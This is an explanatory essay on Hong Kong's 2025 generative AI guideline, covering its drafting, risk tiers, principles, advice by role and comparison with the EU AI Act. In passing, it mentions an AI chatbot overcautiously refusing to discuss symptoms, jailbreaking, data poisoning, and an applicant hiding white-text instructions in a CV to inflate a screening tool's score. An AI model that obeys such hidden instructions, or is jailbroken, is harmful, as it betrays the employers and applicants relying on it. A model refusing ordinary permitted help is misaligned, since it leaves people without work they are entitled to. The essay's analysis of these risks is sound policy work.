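# The Hong Kong Generative AI Technical and Application Guideline: content and reception

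## What is the guideline, and who wrote it?

The Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline is voluntary guidance for people who build, offer or use generative AI in Hong Kong. The government's Digital Policy Office (DPO) published it on 15 April 2025. The launch announcement, *Digital Policy Office releases Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline*, gives its purpose as "practical operational guidance for technology developers, service providers, and users". Tony Wong, the Commissioner for Digital Policy, said at a forum on large AI models that morning that he hoped it would both reduce risks and help spread generative AI through the city. The guideline is therefore part of an effort to promote the technology as much as to control it. The DPO replaced it with a revised text, Version 1.1, in December 2025.

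### Models, services and the three roles

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to instructions, using patterns learned from large amounts of data. Version 1.1 of the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) defines it in much the same way, and stresses that the output is new, whereas older internet services fetch content that is already online.

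Much of the guideline depends on a distinction between a model and a service. A model is the trained system. Its makers first train it on a very large body of mostly unlabelled data, then usually train it further on a smaller, labelled set for a particular task. After that, its internal settings stop changing and it responds to whatever people give it. A service is a product that someone builds around a model so that other people can use it. The guideline's example is ChatGPT, a chat service with one user interface and any of several OpenAI models running behind it.

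The distinction matters because different people can fix different faults. If a model cites a court case that doesn't exist, the cause is how it generates text, and a company that rents the model can check the output but can't fix the cause. If a chat service leaks its customers' conversations, the fault may lie entirely with whoever runs the service, and the model's maker may never have seen the data.

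The Digital Policy Office defines three roles twice in Version 1.1, not quite consistently. In the table of roles, technology developers are the organisations and individuals who create, train and maintain the underlying models. Service providers put those models into applications for customers and stand between developers and users. Users are the people and organisations who use the result, privately or at work. The opening pages' definitions are broader, with developers including anyone who commissions the development of the technology or determines its use, and users including those who publish or pass on generated content.

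A company that hires a contractor to train a model is therefore a developer under the wide definition but perhaps not under the narrow one. Read literally, "determine the use of technology" might even cover a firm that only chooses a chatbot for its staff. The mismatch seems to date from the first edition, since two law firms that summarised it in spring 2025 picked different definitions. DLA Piper's *Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) gives the narrow one, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) describe developers as those who commission the development or determine the use of the technology.

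DLA Piper point out that one organisation can hold several roles at once. For example, a bank might adapt an openly available model to its own documents, offer customers a chatbot built on it, and let staff draft letters with it. The bank would arguably be a developer, certainly a provider, and also a user, so it would have to read the advice for all three roles.

### The commission and the drafting

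The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) drafted the guideline for the DPO. HKGAI was founded in 2023 and builds large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Its money comes from the AI and robotics branch of InnoHK, a government programme that funds research centres.

The earliest official record of the commission is *LCQ18*, the Hong Kong Government's written answer to the Legislative Council on 24 January 2024. Sun Dong, the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, told the legislator Elizabeth Quat that the government had commissioned the InnoHK centre for generative AI to suggest rules on accuracy, responsibility and information security. Sun repeated this a week later in *LCQ5*, the government's reply to another legislator, Duncan Chiu. Neither answer gives a date for the commission, but it must fall between the centre's founding in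 2023 and January 2024.

The DPO did not exist at that point. Its predecessor, the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, was still responsible for the work, and the DPO's name first appears in the government's AI guidance in July 2024. Later official accounts credit the DPO with the commission, which is a fair simplification because it inherited the job.

The DPO published the guideline nearly fifteen months after Sun's first answer. According to the launch announcement, HKGAI drew on its practical experience and industry feedback, and the DPO considered the centre's recommendations before issuing the guideline. Version 1.1 also cites foreign practice, and an appendix surveys the rules in mainland China, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore.

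It is harder to establish who gave the industry feedback, because the official accounts mention only "industry experts" and "feedback collected from the industry", without naming anyone. The timing suggests that any consultation on the full draft was quick. *平衡人工智能安全與創新* ("Balancing AI safety and innovation"), a Digital Policy Office slide deck from late March 2025, describes the guideline as a draft and lists collecting views on it as future work. The finished text came out about three weeks later.

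An editor may have pasted some of those views into Version 1.1 without rewording them. A passage that contrasts open-source with proprietary models ends with the remark that "such a comparison would provide stakeholders with valuable insights", and the advice to developers ends with a prediction that certain measures will improve "the overall effectiveness of the Guideline". Both sentences read like a reviewer's comments. This is a guess, but it would fit a short round of consultation late in the drafting.

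The acknowledgement in Version 1.1 names two institutions, HKGAI and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and three lead authors with posts at both:

- Sirui Han is an assistant professor at HKUST and heads HKGAI's large language model division.
- Yike Guo is HKUST's provost and HKGAI's director.
- Hongying Huang is a special advisor at HKUST and HKGAI's chief operating officer.

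### A drafter with a model of its own

HKGAI is one of the developers the advice applies to. In February 2025, two months before the guideline appeared, it launched HKGAI V1, a language model based on technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to slides by the Digital Policy Office (2025). It had also built a writing assistant for civil servants to help them draft, translate and summarise documents (Digital Policy Office, 2024). By mid-January 2025, staff from about 60 government bureaux and departments had joined a trial of the assistant, officials reported in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's progress report on AI policy, *「制訂‘人工智能+’策略」議案進度報告* (2025).

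In the guideline's terms, HKGAI was a technology developer and a service provider, and much of the Hong Kong government was its user. The Digital Policy Office (DPO), which had to judge HKGAI's recommendations, was also coordinating the trial of HKGAI's product. One slide in the DPO's March deck lists plans both to gather views on the draft guideline and to bring applications of HKGAI V1 to industry and the public.

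There is a decent case for this arrangement. People who have cleaned training data and tried to stop a model from inventing facts know which precautions work and what trade-offs they involve. Officials wanted that knowledge, so they asked HKGAI to develop its recommendations through practice, and the Hong Kong Government presents the result as a distillation of the centre's research experience. A committee of lawyers would have had to consult a model builder. HKGAI is also publicly funded, so it has less to gain from lenient rules than a commercial vendor would.

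As a developer, HKGAI could still gain from drafting the guideline, by setting the standard at what it already does or by presenting its own technical choices as good practice. The most likely example is the discussion of transparency in Version 1.1, which praises an unnamed open-source model for displaying its reasoning and says that proprietary models have "inherent limitations in transparency". HKGAI builds on DeepSeek's models, which are released openly, so the comparison favours its own approach. This is weak evidence of bias, because many people with no stake in the matter also think open models are easier to inspect, and the passage is the same one that ends in what looks like a reviewer's remark.

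Other parts of the text suggest the opposite. The Digital Policy Office's December version places responsibility for accuracy on "developers and providers, not users", and recommends independent audits of developers from the development stage onward. An author trying to reduce HKGAI's obligations would be unlikely to include these provisions, although they are easy to accept in a voluntary document.

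The process behind the guideline looks weaker than its text. Neither HKGAI's original recommendations nor the comments on the draft seem to be public, so an outsider cannot tell what the DPO changed or whether anyone there pushed back. The overlap doesn't seem to have drawn public criticism. DLA Piper identifies HKGAI as the drafter without commenting further. Version 1.1 doesn't discuss the connection, though an attentive reader can work it out from the authors' listed positions.

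### Older guidance from the same government

Of the several documents that preceded the guideline, the most similar is the Ethical AI Framework of 2021. The predecessor of the Digital Policy Office (DPO) wrote it to help government departments plan and run AI projects, and extended it to generative AI in August 2023. The DPO now publishes an adapted edition for organisations in general, the *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework*, on the same web page as the guideline. The framework takes a project team through the life of one project, with twelve principles and a long questionnaire for managers to approve, and it covers all kinds of AI and data analytics. The guideline covers only generative AI and sorts its advice by role.

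The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) enforces Hong Kong's data protection statute and publishes its own guidance. Its Model Personal Data Protection Framework of June 2024 helps organisations comply with the statute when they buy, adapt or use AI systems. Its checklist of March 2025 helps employers write rules for staff who use generative AI at work. HKGAI borrowed from the checklist in Version 1.1, which lists points for a company's internal AI policy and cites the PCPD's document in a footnote.

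### The text and its versions

Version 1.1 has 45 numbered pages. After a short background section, the first chapter explains how generative AI works and where people use it. The second covers risk and governance and sets out the four risk tiers, the five dimensions and the five principles. The third gives practical advice to developers, providers and users in turn. A long appendix contains the survey of foreign rules, an account of Hong Kong's policy, and recommendations for nine sectors, including finance and logistics. The guideline is available in Chinese and English, and the DPO refers readers to the English version where the two differ.

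Little is known about what the DPO changed in December 2025. Version 1.1 has no record of amendments, the DPO's page has only one download and no archive, and a complete copy of the April text is now hard to find. The Digital Policy Office's *人工智能道德框架簡易參考指南* (2025), a quick guide to the Ethical AI Framework that it revised in the same month, does open with a table of revisions. However, the December entry records only that chapters one to six were updated.

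The main structure predates the revision. DLA Piper's note of 30 April 2025 describes the three roles, the four tiers and the five dimensions, and the Digital Policy Office's slides from June show the tiers, the roles and all five principles. A Chinese document-sharing site also hosts the preamble and part of the contents list of what appears to be the April edition, under the title *2025香港生成式人工智能技术与应用指南* (Digital Policy Office, 2025). The preamble matches Version 1.1, and the headings fall on the same pages through the start of the third chapter. The fragment has no version number, so it could conceivably come from the later edition. If it is from April, the revision moved very little in the first half of the document.

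Version 1.1 is most likely a light revision. Its reference list includes three mainland Chinese technical standards on the security of generative AI, all with 2025 in their numbers. If the mainland authorities issued them after 15 April, the revisers must have added them. Elsewhere the text seems not to have been updated, since its examples of the models behind ChatGPT are GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini, all from 2024. However, a changed "should" or "must" could matter to a company and would not show up in a contents list.

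The Digital Policy Office promised at the launch to update the guideline regularly. In July 2026 the office's page showed no version later than 1.1.

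## Which risks does it name, and how does it say they should be governed?

The guideline's second chapter sorts risks by whether they arise from a model or a service. In Version 1.1, the Digital Policy Office lists six "inherent model issues", which are weaknesses of the model itself, and four "service-derived issues", which appear once someone turns a model into a product. The same falsehood can fall under either heading. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a bank has collapsed, that is a model issue. If somebody uses the chatbot to write hundreds of convincing posts about a collapse that never happened, that is a service-derived issue, and a more accurate model would do little to reduce the risk.

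### Faults of the model

The best-known fault is hallucination, which is output that doesn't match the facts or the user's request. The Guideline explains that models compose text from statistical patterns in their training data, with a limited grasp of meaning, so they can combine fragments into an answer that reads well but is false. It says developers can reduce hallucination but can't yet eliminate it.

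The chapter's main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them. The chapter also recommends that service providers offer fact-checking tools, such as a link to an authoritative database, a recommendation that Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner had already highlighted in the April text. This advice is standard, but the chapter overstates what retrieval can do, since a model can still misread a document it has retrieved. A later passage credits retrieval with "ensuring the accuracy and reliability of generated content", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier admission.

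The Guideline distinguishes nine kinds of bias, including algorithmic, cultural, historical and temporal bias. The list is too long to be much use as a checklist, but most of the biases result from unbalanced training data, poor design, and tests that don't detect either problem. The Guideline recommends gathering data from varied sources, examining how it is distributed, and reviewing outputs for discrimination on many grounds, including political opinion, income and lifestyle. It doesn't say how to measure bias or how much is tolerable. The PCPD's 2024 framework is more concrete, explaining how to rebalance a dataset by duplicating examples from an under-represented group or deleting some from an over-represented one.

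Opacity makes the other faults harder to fix and blame harder to assign, because even a model's developers often can't explain how it produced a given output. A slight change in the wording of a question can also produce a substantially different answer. The entry on data integrity covers corrupted data planted by attackers in a training set ("data poisoning"), the gradual drift of real-world data away from what the model learned, and unauthorised changes. Listing poisoning as an inherent limitation is odd because it is an attack, though the damage does end up inside the model.

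The guideline's entry on mathematical reasoning is out of date, and anyone who relied on it would badly underestimate current systems. The drafters write that generative AI tends to do less well on mathematical logic, that even counting is "prone to errors", and that academics still debate whether models reason or merely imitate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, and Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

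### Risks of the service

The four service risks are harmful content, fabricated rumours, jailbreaking (evading a model's safeguards), and data leaks. Rumours and jailbreaking involve someone misusing the service, but harmful content and leaks can also affect people who use it as intended. For example, a chatbot may produce discriminatory remarks in an ordinary conversation.

The guideline's explanation of misuse is mostly economic. Generative AI makes convincing text, images and video cheap and quick to produce, and the public struggles to tell them from the real thing. Safeguards help, but the guideline acknowledges that people keep finding new ways around them. It asks developers to filter user inputs and label generated content, and it asks users to verify content. Filtering inputs is a reasonable first defence against crude requests, but it works less well against the evasion the guideline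 describes, because people learn to disguise what they want.

A short passage on free expression cites the speech rights in the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, and calls for clear legal boundaries. It then suggests prohibiting four kinds of use: instructions for violence, obscene material, malicious code, and faked media or false information intended for fraud or "public disruption". "Public disruption" is much vaguer than fraud or malicious code, which are fairly easy to recognise. The guideline also never defines a rumour, so a provider who tries to filter rumours has to decide alone what counts as one.

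Chat services collect whatever people type, the files they upload and sometimes data from their devices, and any of this can leak while the service transmits or processes it. The model may also repeat a user's confidential information in an answer, or expose documents that the service has connected to it for retrieval. The Guideline's main remedy for hallucination, RAG, gives the model access to more documents, but the Guideline doesn't discuss the added risk of a leak if some of those documents are confidential.

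The remedies for leaks include strict access controls and a careful choice of where the model runs. A firm with sensitive data might run an open model on its own machines instead of sending prompts to an outside company. The Guideline also recommends federated learning, in which many devices or servers train a shared model on their own data and share only model updates. This reduces exposure during training but doesn't prevent leaks when employees paste client files into a public chatbot.

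The Guideline covers intellectual property in less detail than any other risk. Problems can arise when developers unknowingly train on copyrighted works, when a model's output closely resembles an existing work, or when a team breaches the licence of a model or component it borrowed. The Guideline tells teams to read and comply with those licences. On training data, it tells developers to respect intellectual property rights and describes a continuing debate over whether the law should allow an exception, but it doesn't explain how to assemble a lawful training set.

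### The life cycle and human oversight

Version 1.1 then covers much of the same ground again, in the order in which a project would meet it:

1. In planning and data collection, the dangers are poisoned or biased data, private information and copyrighted works. The team should check its sources, filter out harmful material and obtain authorisation.
2. In model development, a model may fit its training data so closely that it produces near-copies, or learn so little that it can't follow instructions. Developers should choose tests that reveal both problems.
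3. In deployment and integration, components may clash, or one may inherit access rights that it shouldn't have. Providers should test the whole system, build in backups and restrict permissions.
4. In usage and maintenance, the system meets the public, and harmful output, exposed data and disputes over copyright become live problems.

This is probably the most usable part of the chapter because it shows a team when to look for each problem. For instance, poisoned data is much easier to remove before training than after.

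The Guideline also says that, at every stage, the need for human oversight grows with the impact. It describes two arrangements. In "collaborative" models, human judgment complements the AI in less consequential decisions. In "human-dominated" models, people make the decisions and the AI only assists.

The rule is sound, but the explanation of it is confusing. The guideline says that collaborative systems need limited oversight "due to smaller data volumes", but the amount of data has little to do with how much harm a system can do. A system that reads one page of medical notes can do more harm than one that reads a million film reviews. The PCPD offers a clearer scale with three levels. In a high-risk system, a person keeps control of each decision ("human-in-the-loop"). At the middle level, a person supervises and steps in when necessary ("human-in-command"). Where the risk is low, the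 system may act without intervention ("human-out-of-the-loop"). The guideline uses "human-in-the-loop" for its own high-risk tier without explaining it, so readers will need the PCPD's definition.

### The four risk tiers

The most quoted part of the chapter is a scheme that divides AI systems into four tiers and sets measures for each. The table lists the examples and measures from Version 1.1.

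| Risk tier | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that cause harm or affect human safety; subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for development or deployment |
| High | Healthcare diagnostics; autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments, meaning formal checks against set requirements; a human in the loop; real-time monitoring |
| Limited | Recruitment tools; educational AI | Transparency obligations; a way for users to opt out; annual compliance audits |
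| Low | Spam filters; creative tools | Self-certification |

The tiers and their examples date from April 2025. Marketing-Interactive's *Policy office*, a news report on the launch, repeats the original paragraph almost in full. Comparing it with Version 1.1 shows one of the few identifiable changes in the December revision. The "proportionate regulatory approach" of the April text became a "proportionate governance approach". Low-risk applications used to "face minimal regulatory burden" and now "face minimal risks", which is circular and looks like a hasty edit. The Digital Policy Office's *AI Governance in Hong Kong* (2026), a January slide deck, still listed the measures under "Regulatory Strategy", but by May *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance*, by the acting commissioner, Cheung (2026), used "Governance Strategy".

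The measures stayed the same. The wording may have changed because "regulatory" made voluntary advice sound like a plan for legislation. Marketing-Interactive had reported that the office "urged the government to ban" certain systems.

ONC Lawyers' *Shaping Hong Kong's AI Future* (2025) praises the tiers for ensuring proportionality. Few people would object to the aim of putting more effort into a diagnostic system than into a spam filter, but it is hard to see how a company would apply the tiers to a product that isn't among the examples.

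The Guideline gives no procedure for placing a system in a tier, and its definitions are too loose to settle the matter. "Moderate societal impact" could describe almost anything, and the top two tiers overlap. Read literally, the ban on uses "affecting human safety" would cover autonomous vehicles, which the next tier permits under supervision. The ban is presumably meant for systems that threaten people's safety by design. The Guideline calls such threats "existential", but its examples are much milder than human extinction, which the word suggests in debates about AI.

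The guideline also doesn't name anyone to carry out the measures. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, but the guideline doesn't identify an assessor or a standard. Limited-risk systems need an annual audit, but it doesn't specify the criteria. For self-certification, it isn't clear what the company certifies or who receives the certificate.

Another problem is that several of the examples aren't typical generative AI. A spam filter sorts messages, and an autonomous vehicle mainly perceives its surroundings and steers, so they look like examples from a scheme for AI in general. The central case, a general-purpose chatbot, has no obvious tier, because the same chatbot could write a poem (low risk), rank job applicants (limited) and suggest a diagnosis (high). The tier has to depend on how the chatbot is used, so a model's developer often can't know it in advance.

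An image generator is one of the "creative tools" that need only self-certification. But it can produce deepfakes and images of identity documents, which the Digital Policy Office describes as "high-risk AI-generated content" in its advice to developers.

Other Hong Kong guidance fills some of these gaps. The PCPD lists factors for judging risk, including the sensitivity of the data and the probability, severity and duration of any harm. The Digital Policy Office's separate Ethical AI Framework includes an impact assessment template and a review of high-risk applications by an organisation's IT board or chief information officer. A company could use these to decide which tier its system belongs in and who signs it off, but the tier passage doesn't refer to either document.

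### The comparison with the European Union

DLA Piper noted in April 2025 that the tiers resemble the EU's approach. The four tier names match those used in the Guideline's appendix to summarise the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, but the tiers' contents differ, most clearly for recruitment and education.

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk either because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant articles as amended in July 2026. Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. In education, it covers systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone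 should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Hong Kong's guideline puts "recruitment tools" and "educational AI" in the limited tier without distinguishing between uses.

The mismatch is only partial. A chatbot that explains algebra but doesn't grade anyone doesn't seem to fall under the Act's education entries. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, unless it profiles applicants, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk. A provider who claims the exemption must document the reasoning before the system goes on sale and must also register the system.

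Hong Kong's own privacy regulator is closer to the EU on this point. In June 2024, ten months before the guideline came out, the PCPD named the assessment of job applicants as a use that may carry higher risk, alongside decisions on credit and welfare. A Hong Kong employer with a CV-screening tool therefore gets different advice from two official documents. The guideline suggests transparency, an opt-out and a yearly audit, while the PCPD's document suggests that a person should keep control of the decision. The cautious course is to do both, since nothing in the guideline advises against human control. The drafters themselves recommend more than their tier requires when AI grades students' work: their appendix says that teachers should always review the final results.

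Hong Kong's guideline sometimes looks stricter than the EU's rules. According to *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, the EU imposes transparency duties on limited-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. On paper, the guideline adds opt-outs and annual audits for its limited-risk tier and asks for self-certification even for a spam filter. That requirement seems excessive, and the drafters probably don't expect many people to follow it.

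A larger difference is how the tiers are enforced. Under the Act, only designated bodies may carry out third-party assessments of high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines for systems within its remit, as set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The same regulation bans AI systems whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, in force since 2 December 2026, also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator without such safeguards could therefore be illegal to market in the EU and still count as a low-risk "creative tool" in Hong Kong's table, although making or sharing the images might break other laws.

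Much of the EU system isn't operating yet, however. The 2026 regulation delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a fair argument for Hong Kong's lighter approach, because a small jurisdiction would struggle to build assessment bodies that the EU has had trouble setting up. It doesn't explain why the guideline puts recruitment in a lower tier, since changing the tier would have required no extra resources.

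### Five dimensions and five principles

Alongside the tiers, the guideline lists five dimensions, which are areas to check for risk, and five principles, which are rules of conduct. Someone planning a hospital chatbot would use the dimensions to find out what could go wrong, such as a leak of patient records, and the principles to decide how to act, for example by telling patients about the chatbot's limits.

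The five dimensions vary in how much guidance they contain:

- **Personal data privacy** covers the collection, accuracy, retention, use and security of personal data, openness about how an organisation handles it, and people's right to see and correct it. These headings closely follow Hong Kong's privacy statute.
- **Intellectual property** covers training data and generated content, with the unsettled debate over exceptions for training.
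- **Crime prevention** includes both criminals' use of AI, especially deepfakes for fraud and impersonation, and the police's use of it. The drafters want police use to be transparent enough to keep public trust.
- **Reliability and trustworthiness** is partly about stable performance and partly about who answers for errors. The drafters call for a mechanism to allocate responsibility among developers, operators and users, then concede that a model's opacity makes it hard to trace where an error came from.
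- **System security** covers unauthorised access, attacks on models and data poisoning. It assigns monitoring to developers and users but leaves out service providers, who usually run the system. This is probably a slip, since the advice to providers does include monitoring.

The principles are compliance with the law, security and transparency, accuracy and reliability, fairness and objectivity, and practicality and efficiency. Several restate a dimension as an instruction. Accuracy and reliability is close to the reliability dimension, security appears in both lists, and legal compliance covers privacy and copyright. Fairness has no dimension of its own, so a team searching for risks would do better to go through both lists. If it used only the dimensions, it could easily miss a chatbot that gives worse answers to one ethnic group, unless it treated bias as a reliability problem.

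Under the compliance principle, if a service covers an industry or country with stricter rules, everyone involved should follow those rules. A Hong Kong company that sells its recruitment tool in Europe should therefore prepare for the EU's high-risk requirements, regardless of the guideline's own table.

The principle of practicality and efficiency is unusual because the other four mostly restrain people. Under it, developers and providers should keep making generative AI more useful by improving models and finding new applications across industries. DLA Piper introduced it with the word "interestingly", and ONC Lawyers also singled it out. The principle is consistent with the publisher's wish to see the technology spread, as is a passage in the middle of the life-cycle section, where the guideline moves from discussing risky training data to recommending voice assistants for government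 hotlines.

Part of the principle is uncontroversial. Fixing a model that ignores its instructions or gives irrelevant answers makes it safer as well as more useful. Excessive caution also has real drawbacks, for instance if a medical chatbot refuses to discuss symptoms at all. A list containing only restraints would give developers no reason to avoid that.

The other part, the call to explore "complex scenarios, and multiple industries", can conflict with the rest of the chapter, because new applications in medicine or transport often belong in a higher tier. The Guideline doesn't rank its five principles, so it doesn't help a company decide whether to launch a useful product now or test it for another six months. The Ethical AI Framework loosely orders its twelve principles, with transparency and reliability as foundations for the other ten, but efficiency isn't one of the twelve. The PCPD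 gives the more practical advice to decide each trade-off in its context and write down the reasons.

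## What does it advise developers, service providers and users to do?

An invented case helps show how the advice in the guideline's third chapter fits together. A recruitment firm in Hong Kong pays a model company for access to a large language model. The firm uses it to build a tool that reads CVs, scores them against a job description and writes a short comment on each applicant. It sells the tool to employers, including a hotel.

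The model company is the technology developer, the recruitment firm is the service provider, and the hotel is the user. The firm also becomes a developer if it trains the model further on past hiring decisions. The applicants have none of these roles because they never use the tool, although its scores matter most to them. The chapter protects them mainly as people whose personal data others handle.

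Most of the advice predates the December revision. In May 2025, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner described the guideline's advice on specialist teams and testing before release, and Hauzen's *Navigating Hong Kong's New Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) mentions pilot projects and independent evaluation from the development stage.

### Developers: four teams, tests and audits

In Version 1.1, the Digital Policy Office advises developers to set up four teams:

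- The data team, under a named leader, obtains data lawfully, keeps it secure and balances it to prevent discrimination. It should also align the data with facts and "appropriate values", which the drafters don't define.
- The algorithm engineering team fixes vulnerabilities and makes the model's answers more reliable and easier to explain.
- The quality control team tests the model before release, including its resistance to attacks and its tendency to leak data.
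- The compliance team reviews finished products for harm to social order, public safety and ethical standards, and documents how they work.

A large model company probably already has all four under other names, but a five-person start-up doesn't. The Guideline has no reduced version, so the list is best read as four jobs that somebody has to do.

The advice on testing is more specific. Developers should involve users, keep a way for people to intervene, and measure performance with figures such as precision, recall and accuracy. Suppose 200 people apply to the hotel and 40 are suitable. The tool shortlists 50, of whom 30 are suitable. Its precision (the share of the shortlist that is suitable) is 30/50, or 60%. Its recall (the share of suitable people who reach the shortlist) is 30/40, or 75%. It also correctly rejects 140 people, so its accuracy is 170/200, or 85%. Accuracy alone is a poor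 measure of performance, because a tool that rejected everybody would still be 80% accurate.

The Guideline sets no minimum for any of these figures and doesn't suggest calculating them separately for different groups. The figures would be the same even if the ten suitable people the tool missed were all over fifty. Although the advice appears under developers, the recruitment firm would have to run this test, because the model company doesn't know what the hotel is looking for.

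The Guideline also advises developers to disclose their model architectures, their evaluation metrics and, "where feasible", the sources of their training data. That exception would let a company that fears copyright claims disclose very little about its data. The recruitment firm would probably learn most from the evaluations, which could show whether anyone had tested the model on CVs in Chinese.

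The Guideline recommends independent audits that start during development and cover accuracy, bias, harmful output and privacy. It doesn't specify who counts as independent or whether the developer must show the results to its customers. Without the results, the recruitment firm can't use the audit to choose a model.

### Providers: what to check before and after launch

A provider should start with a base model that complies with Hong Kong's laws and social ethics. The Digital Policy Office does not list such models, so the recruitment firm has to rely on the developer's documents and its own tests. The firm is then responsible for ensuring that its service produces no illegal, "non-compliant" or "inappropriate" content. Nobody could meet this standard literally, because models hallucinate and users can jailbreak them, so a fair reading is that the firm should take serious precautions and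 act quickly when they fail.

The guideline advises providers to collect no more data than they need, encrypt sensitive material, obtain explicit consent, handle complaints and let users opt out of having their data train future models. In the recruitment case, the user is the hotel but the data is about the applicants. The hotel could leave thousands of CVs available for training without any applicant having a say, unless privacy law stopped it. The opt-out for limited-risk systems, the tier that includes recruitment tools, also belongs to the "user". The guideline does ask providers to respect the rights of "data subjects", which would cover applicants, but it doesn't extend either opt-out to them. The firm could avoid the problem by not training on CVs.

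The guideline also calls for services to be traceable and auditable, but an earlier passage allows providers to log usage only with the user's consent. If the hotel refuses, the firm may be unable to work out why the tool ranked somebody last. The firm could make logging a condition of the contract and set a fixed date for deleting the logs.

The guideline advises service providers to assess risk at four levels, which the table applies to the CV tool. The questions in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the guideline.

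| Level | What to examine | A question for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Errors, gaps, duplicates, bias, leaks | Do the training examples include people who took career breaks? |
| Algorithm and model | Logical flaws, security, explainability, stability | Can an applicant raise the score by hiding instructions in white text? |
| Application scenario | Law, industry standards, misinformation, social harm | Does the tool invent qualifications, or disadvantage one sex? |
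| Operation and management | Infrastructure, staff, outside suppliers | What happens if the model company withdraws the model? |

The guideline advises providers to run a small pilot with clear aims and limits before a wide launch. The recruitment firm could try the tool on one hotel department's vacancies while recruiters score the same CVs without seeing the tool's results. The guideline's list of things to study in a pilot includes feasibility, efficiency, cost and performance but not fairness, so the firm would have to add that.

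After launch, the provider should monitor the service, reassess it after significant changes and regularly hire independent auditors to check quality, safety and compliance. A new version of the underlying model would surely count as a significant change, but the recruitment firm might not hear about it unless its contract required notice.

### Users: checking, disclosure and office rules

The Guideline advises users to verify AI output before they rely on it. At the hotel, a manager would therefore read the CVs and not just approve the tool's ranking. The Guideline doesn't specify how many CVs to read. Checking only the shortlist would catch bad recommendations but miss good applicants whom the tool had rejected, so the manager should at least read a sample of the rejected CVs.

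The Digital Policy Office also advises users to remove identifying details from personal data before entering it, to prefer services that don't train on what customers submit, and to delete stored data regularly. The hotel can easily remove names and addresses, but a detailed career history may still identify someone.

The Guideline advises users to disclose AI's involvement in producing content "or decision-making". It suggests watermarks, labels, metadata and digital signatures, which work better for pictures than for hiring decisions. The hotel could disclose its use of AI in a sentence in the job advertisement. Copyright matters less for the screening, but if the hotel publishes an advertisement that the model wrote, it should check that the text doesn't copy a substantial part of someone else's work. The Guideline also suggests searching for trade mark and patent problems, which is a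 lot to ask of an ordinary user.

The Guideline's fifteen-point list for an employer's internal policy comes from the PCPD's checklist. It covers which tools, devices and staff to allow, what people may type in, how they may use and store the output, who reviews it, how to report a leak, and the consequences for breaking the rules. This is the easiest part of the chapter to put into practice. The hotel could turn it into a two-page policy in an afternoon, including a rule against pasting CVs into a public chatbot.

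The chapter is less useful if the tool acts by itself, for example by rejecting applicants and booking interviews. Version 1.1 mentions AI agents, which take actions as well as producing content, but gives developers, service providers and users no separate advice on them. The PCPD published guidance on agents and personal data in 2026.

### Who is responsible for a false statement?

Suppose the tool falsely writes that an applicant was once convicted of theft, and the hotel forwards the comment to a sister company. The Digital Policy Office's advice to developers places responsibility for accuracy on developers and providers, "not users". Its advice to users "ultimately holds the content disseminator responsible" for generated content that may affect society, the economy or culture. The hotel would therefore be responsible under the advice to users but not under the advice to developers.

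The two rules are compatible if they concern different acts, which is probably the intended reading. The model company and the recruitment firm are responsible for building a tool that invents convictions and for failing to warn about it. The hotel is responsible for passing on a serious allegation without checking it, so all three can be at fault.

However, the wording doesn't quite support this reading. The table of roles lists "content verification" among users' responsibilities, which is hard to separate from accuracy, and "ultimately" suggests that the last person in the chain is fully responsible. The reading also doesn't help if the hotel tells nobody and just rejects the applicant. The second rule then doesn't apply, because the hotel has disseminated nothing, but the hotel has still ignored the advice not to adopt AI output without human judgment. The guideline doesn't explain how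 to divide responsibility when several parties are careless.

The conflict may be an editing mistake. The "not users" sentence comes just before the passage that reads like a reviewer's comment, and it is much blunter than the text around it. If someone added it late, perhaps nobody checked it against the advice to users.

Hong Kong's banking regulator is clearer with the firms it supervises. Raymond Chan, an executive director of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said the regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a problem with its internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). By that logic, the hotel couldn't blame the tool, even if it had a claim against the recruitment firm.

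The general legal position on liability remains unsettled. At a briefing in September 2026, the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, said that a working group would study who should be liable when an AI product causes an accident. The Chief Executive, John Lee, said at the same briefing that the Digital Policy Office will require strict declarations that AI products bought by the government meet official requirements. The hotel could ask the recruitment firm for a similar declaration and a contract that settles who pays for which mistakes. That contract wouldn't bind the applicant, who might still have a claim against either of them.

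### Watermarks that nobody can remove

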